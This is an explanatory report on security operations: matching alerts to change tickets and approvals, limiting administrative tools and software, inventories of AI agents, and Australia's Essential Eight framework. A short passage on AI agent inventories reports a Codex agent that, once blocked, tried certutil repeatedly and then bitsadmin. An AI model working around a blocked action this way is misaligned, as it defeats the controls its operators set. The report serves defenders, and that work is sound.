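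Emergency access can also be checked against records of emergencies. One of Canale's rules flags such access when the on-call system sent no page (an urgent call) in the previous hour. This check addresses an attack that the small trained model often missed. The model's context included whether the person was on call but no list of recent pages, so it could not directly detect that a page was missing.

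An intruder could still wait for a real outage, or cause one, and then use emergency access as the on-call engineer would. The analyst would have to look at what the person did with that access, which may be difficult. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry can show that someone opened an interactive session but not what they did in it, and that a skilled insider can easily get around many session-recording tools.

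Out-of-date inventories cause the check to reject some approved work and accept some connections it should reject. If IT gave Dana a new laptop yesterday and nobody updated the inventory, her approved work will fail the check. If the inventory still lists a laptop she returned last year, a connection from it will pass. Barrett and colleagues warn that poor data leads to incorrect security decisions. A SOC can record why each comparison failed and have IT correct the inventory, but this will reveal only the errors that cause mismatches. To find the old laptop's entry, someone has to review the inventory itself.

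Vague tickets are worse because they match too much. A ticket for "server maintenance, all week" would cover Dana's task and nearly anything else. The fix is to require specific fields and reject tickets that leave them blank. For a software update, the ticket could include the hash of the program to install, so the analyst can check whether the task starts exactly that program. Filling in these fields takes administrators more time, and if the form is too demanding, they may copy an old ticket or not file one.

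Such strictness can also overload the SOC. If vague tickets caused another 10% of harmless alerts to fail the check in the example SOC, the number of unmatched alerts would double to about 2,000 a day. A company can estimate its own number beforehand by running the check on a month of old alerts.

### Careless approvals and stolen accounts

An approval is weak evidence if the approver didn't read the request. Barrett and colleagues note that reviewers can fall into approving requests without scrutiny, and that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or senior colleague, particularly in person. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterward, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals. Approvers can also judge a narrow request such as "Create this task on FS-02" better than a broad one such as "administrator access for two hours", because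 the narrow request specifies what they are agreeing to.

The speed of an approval may be a clue to an attack. In one type of attack in Canale's simulation, a second person approves a sensitive request within seconds, and then somebody changes a running job. Fast approval alone doesn't prove an attack, since the two people may have discussed the change beforehand.

An intruder who controls Dana's account may be able to open a ticket in her name. The ticket would match the log in every field because the same person wrote the ticket and took the logged action. It isn't an authorization record by the definition above, so the check should ignore any ticket that the acting account approved or that someone opened or edited after the action. An intruder with administrator rights over the ticket system could also rewrite approvals, so a company should keep them in storage that nobody can alter, as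 CISA recommends for logs.

The approval then has to come from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Barrett and colleagues describe two methods that protect against different threats.

| Threat | A second employee must approve | The requester must confirm on a secured phone |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls one employee's computer | Protects | Protects |
| An intruder controls many company computers | May fail, because the intruder can approve as the second employee | Protects |
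| An employee abuses their own access | Protects, unless the second employee is careless or involved | Doesn't protect |

Using both gives strong protection against most combinations of these threats, but it slows people down, so a company would probably reserve it for risky actions. These might include creating a task on an important file server, but wouldn't include restarting a printer.

### Permission doesn't show intent

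An insider with real permission can pass every check against authorization records. If Dana has an approved ticket to copy the customer database to a new server, the transfer will match the ticket even if she plans to sell the data. The check correctly finds that the work was authorized, but authorization isn't evidence of her intentions. Narrow, temporary permissions limit what she can take, and a second approver might ask why the copy is necessary. Detecting the theft requires other evidence, such as a second copy going to a destination the ticket doesn't mention.

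Approved software can cause the same problem without a dishonest employee. Many SolarWinds customers presumably had a ticket for the Orion update that contained the backdoor, and the installation would have matched the ticket in every field. But nobody at those companies had approved what the intruders did next, such as briefly changing an existing scheduled task to run their own tool. A company that compared changes to scheduled tasks with its tickets would have had a reason to investigate that change.

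## Does restricting programs and administrative tools leave intruders fewer innocent explanations?

A company can compare alerts with authorization records only after somebody has used a tool, but it can also decide beforehand which programs may run on which computers and who may use them. If nobody has a legitimate reason to use a tool on a particular computer, an intruder who uses it there has no routine activity to imitate.

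### How a restriction changes the odds

If legitimate use of a tool falls tenfold and intruders' use stays the same, the odds that an observed use is an attack rise tenfold.

Suppose the administrators in the running example use PsExec 1,000 times a month from their office computers, and an intruder uses it once. The company then sets up two administration machines and allows PsExec only from those.

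| Stage | Legitimate uses a month from ordinary computers | Intruder's uses | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Most administrators have switched | 100 | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Nearly all have switched | 10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |

With 100 uses a month, an analyst could investigate all of them, about three a day. The task's name, the evening hour and Microsoft's signature would still look innocent, but none of them would explain why PsExec ran on the reception laptop.

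To enforce the rule, besides blocking PsExec on ordinary computers, the company has to make its login system accept administrators' accounts only from the two machines. If it only blocked PsExec, an intruder could bring other software that works the same way. The file server can't refuse all connections from ordinary computers, because employees open their documents over the same Windows file-sharing protocol that PsExec uses.

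An intruder who takes over one of those machines benefits from the rule, because analysts expect to see PsExec there. The intruder's command would be one among nearly 1,000 legitimate ones, and the analyst would again have to rely on authorization records.

Intruders may also switch tools. If legitimate use of PsExec falls tenfold but nine in ten intruders stop using it, the odds go back to 1 to 1,000. Switching helps them only if the new tool is still in ordinary use on that computer, so a company gains more by restricting many tools at once. CISA (2024) and its partner agencies recommend choosing a minimal set of administrative tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or alerting on all others.

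### Approving programs by signer, path or hash

Application control allows only approved programs and scripts to run on a computer. CISA writes that it channels activity "through a narrow path that is easier to monitor". Windows has two built-in systems for this, AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control, which can also cover installers and libraries.

| Rule approves | Advantage | What it leaves open |
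|---|---|---|
| Everything from a given signer | Keeps working after updates | All the signer's other programs, and malware signed with a stolen key |
| Everything in a given folder | Easy to set up | Any file that an intruder can write to the folder |
| One file, by its hash | Approves only that exact file | A malicious file that the company approved by mistake; every update also needs a new rule |

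A rule that approves everything Microsoft signed also approves PsExec, certutil, msbuild and most other living-off-the-land tools. Many companies would start with such a rule, because Windows can't work without its own components. It stops a lot of ordinary malware but hardly affects an intruder who uses only Microsoft's programs. CISA warns against such blanket approvals and recommends separate rules for different business roles. For example, a developer's computer could run msbuild while an accountant's could not.

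A rule can also refer to a program's name, but it should use the original name in the signed header, not the file name.

These rules determine whether a program may start, generally regardless of its arguments. If schtasks is on the approved list, an administrator and an intruder can both create tasks with it. However, the rules also apply to the program that a task starts. In the running example, an unapproved program in C:\ProgramData would not run, so the intruder would have to make the task start an approved tool such as PowerShell.

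In the Notepad++ compromise, a rule that trusted Bitdefender would have let the renamed Bitdefender program run. A rule covering libraries could still have blocked log.dll, which Bitdefender hadn't signed. The SolarWinds backdoor would have passed a signer rule or a folder rule, and a hash rule once a company had approved the update.

### Block lists and limits on PowerShell

Microsoft publishes block rules for legitimate programs, such as msbuild, that intruders can use to run unapproved code despite application control. Computerworld's *Tighten application whitelisting and test your backups more often, ACSC says* reports that in 2019 Australia's government began to require these rules at the highest level of its security model.

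The list is meant to stop unapproved code, so it doesn't help much when an intruder uses an approved tool for its normal purpose, such as copying the account database with ntdsutil. A company whose developers need msbuild also has to make an exception for them.

PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode allows most ordinary commands but blocks features that let a script call Windows functions directly or load other code. Many attack scripts depend on those features. With application control, a company can let approved scripts use the full language and constrain the rest. An intruder can still use ordinary commands to search event logs, as Volt Typhoon did. A company should also remove PowerShell 2.0, which has no constrained mode, because an intruder could start it to avoid the restrictions.

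### Limiting what administrators can do

Just Enough Administration is a PowerShell feature that gives each administrator a short list of permitted commands on a server. The server can run them under a temporary privileged account, so the administrator's own account needs no special rights there. Dana, the administrator in the running example, might be able to restart the backup service on FS-02 but not create a scheduled task, and an intruder with her password would have the same limits.

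The list needs careful design, because one command that can start any program may undo the restriction. The feature also has little effect if Dana's account keeps full rights on the server and can reach it another way.

Dedicated administration workstations are computers used only for administrative work. CISA recommends giving them first to the people who manage Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organization's accounts and computers. Since nobody reads email or browses the web on these machines, an intruder has fewer ways to infect them.

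Such restrictions also make some logins suspicious in themselves. Under another CISA rule, accounts that can administer the whole Windows network should log in only to domain controllers. If such an account logged in to FS-02, the analyst would have a reason to investigate before reading the task's name.

With temporary privileges, also called just-in-time administration, Dana gets administrator rights only for a particular job. If she has them for eight hours a week, an intruder with her password can use them for less than 5% of the week. But administrative activity also looks most normal during those hours. As with change tickets, someone other than Dana should approve each request.

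### Remote management products and cloud apps

CISA suggests choosing one remote access product and a second as backup, and disabling the rest. An analyst who finds a third product would then know that it shouldn't be there. In the Acronis data described earlier, most computers had at least one remote tool besides the company's own, so many organizations would have to remove some.

A rule that approves software by its signer allows an intruder's copy of ScreenConnect as well as the company's, because the vendor signed both. The company also has to restrict which server the product connects to. Even then, an intruder who steals a technician's login can use the approved server.

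In Microsoft's cloud, a company can stop employees from giving apps access to data on their own. An employee who wants an app then sends a request, and an administrator checks the app's publisher, permissions and reply URL. Once this restriction is in place, an employee's wish for an AI assistant no longer explains why a new app can read somebody's mail, and the analyst can look for the administrator's decision.

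An administrator can still approve a malicious app by mistake, and the Salesforce callers succeeded by persuading privileged users to do so. The approval rule also doesn't affect apps that already have access, such as the test app that Midnight Blizzard took over or the Salesloft Drift integrations, so a company needs to review its existing apps too.

### Inventories of AI agents

If a company doesn't know which AI agents its employees use, an analyst can attribute almost any burst of strange commands to somebody's coding agent. The software company GitLab publishes a security standard under which every agent has a known owner and every action can be traced to both the agent and the person who triggered it.

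Many companies seem far from this. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 82% of organizations had unknown AI agents. The figure appears in an announcement by Airlock Digital, which sells software for finding and controlling agents and so has an interest in a high number.

Airlock's product checks each action a supported agent requests against the customer's rules before the action runs. If the rules forbid it, the product can return an explanation or an alternative, so that the agent doesn't keep trying other methods. This might prevent sequences like the one Sophos saw, in which Codex tried certutil repeatedly and then bitsadmin. The announcement includes no test results.

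An intruder who controls the agent would also see the explanation. CISA advises limiting access to defensive settings because intruders can read them and adapt, so administrators should probably keep these explanations brief. An inventory has a limit similar to that of application control, since it can show that Claude Code is allowed on a computer but not who is giving it instructions.

### What Australia's Essential Eight requires

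The *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) requires many of these restrictions, and each of its levels adds to the one before. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has updated the model regularly since publishing it.

| Area | Level One | Level Two adds | Level Three adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers with application control | Workstations | Internet-facing servers | All other servers |
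| Folders it covers | User profiles and temporary folders | All other folders | No change |
| Block lists | None | Microsoft's list of programs | Microsoft's list of vulnerable drivers |
| Administrators' access | Separate accounts, generally without email or web access | Jump servers (controlled machines through which administrators connect), and an end to access after 45 days without use | Dedicated workstations and temporary privileges |
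| PowerShell | None | Central logging of scripts | Constrained mode, and removal of version 2.0 |

FS-02 is an internal file server, so only Level Three requires application control on it. A company could fully meet Level Two and still let the intruder's task start an unapproved program there. The directorate also warns that Level Three won't stop an intruder willing to spend enough time, money and effort.

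In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate launched a successor to the Essential Eight. The agency's *ASD Essentials* describes the new framework, which has separate chapters for company IT, industrial systems and cloud services. It specifies outcomes and lets organizations choose how to achieve them, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. The agency is keeping both frameworks during the transition, and government bodies face assessment against both in 2027.

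The cloud chapter fills a gap in the Essential Eight. An official quoted in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* said it was designed for computers on a company's own premises and doesn't translate well to online services. But giving organizations more choice could make the two frameworks' results hard to compare, since two companies may achieve the same outcome with different restrictions.

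### How much the restrictions help

The effect of restrictions on the odds follows from simple arithmetic, but there are few good measurements of it. CISA's testing teams often found living-off-the-land tools available to every user, and CISA writes that such tests show how an intruder could take over a whole Windows network with little or no spending on tools. These tests show what can happen without restrictions, but the agencies don't compare the organizations tested with others that had restricted the tools.

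They also give no figures on how often employees need administrative tools. CISA states that a typical business user "will never open a command prompt", which is probably too strong, because a help desk might ask an employee to open one. But if such cases are rare, restricting the command prompt would inconvenience few people.

According to Computerworld, the Australian agency has said that the Essential Eight can prevent the overwhelming majority of the incidents it investigates. The agency publishes the Essential Eight itself, and its claim covers all eight measures together, including software updates and backups. The claim doesn't show how much application control contributes, or how well application control works against intruders who use only approved tools.

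Huntress's survey of cloud apps provides some indirect evidence. Nearly all its reports of legitimate but rarely used apps were correct, which fits the idea that a legitimate tool is much stronger evidence of an attack where legitimate use is rare. However, Huntress sells this kind of detection, and nobody had restricted the apps as an experiment.

A company could measure the effect itself by counting PsExec uses from ordinary computers for a month before the rule and a month after, and having a testing team use PsExec in both months. Comparing how many of the team's uses analysts escalated in each month would show whether the rule changed their decisions or only reduced the number of alerts.

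### Broken workflows, exceptions and small companies

Application control can stop legitimate work. An accounting program might run an unapproved script only at the end of each quarter, so nobody would notice the problem until the script failed. Companies can reduce this risk by first running the rules in audit mode, which records what the rules would have blocked but lets it run. A one-month trial could miss the quarterly script, so the trial should cover at least one full business cycle.

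A company can also raise alerts without blocking anything. Much of the improvement in the odds comes from administrators changing where they work, which happens whether the software blocks PsExec elsewhere or only reports it. Blocking also stops the intruder, but an alert-only rule is a reasonable start for a tool that somebody may need in an emergency.

Exceptions gradually undo the benefit. Suppose the company has reduced PsExec use on ordinary computers to 100 times a month, and exceptions for several teams then bring it back to 500. The odds that any given use is an attack fall from 1:100 to 1:500. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organizations to keep exceptions few and narrow, document and approve them, and review them regularly. An organization with appropriate exceptions can still meet a maturity level, so its rating alone doesn't show how many exceptions it has.

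Even large organizations find the requirements difficult. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22% of Australian federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2025, compared with 15% a year earlier and 25% in 2023. The agency attributes the drop since 2023 to stricter requirements, so the lower figure may not mean that security got worse. The overall rating depends on all eight measures, so an entity may have failed for reasons unrelated to application control.

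The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* criticizes the model's lack of flexibility and instead has agencies judge how effectively each control reduces risk. This could help an agency that can't restrict an old but essential program, but it also requires more judgment from assessors.

Small companies may not have those people. In Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the head of the Australian Computer Society warns that businesses will struggle to apply the new guidance without access to skilled staff. Australia has more than 400 government-registered security assessors, but they mostly serve governments and large businesses.

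A small company could start without a complete list of approved programs by removing unused remote management tools, requiring approval for new cloud apps, and keeping administrators' accounts off ordinary computers. It probably has fewer programs and administrators than a large company, and so fewer exceptions to maintain. If an outside provider manages its computers, the provider has to agree to the same limits, because its technicians may be the only people who use PsExec there.
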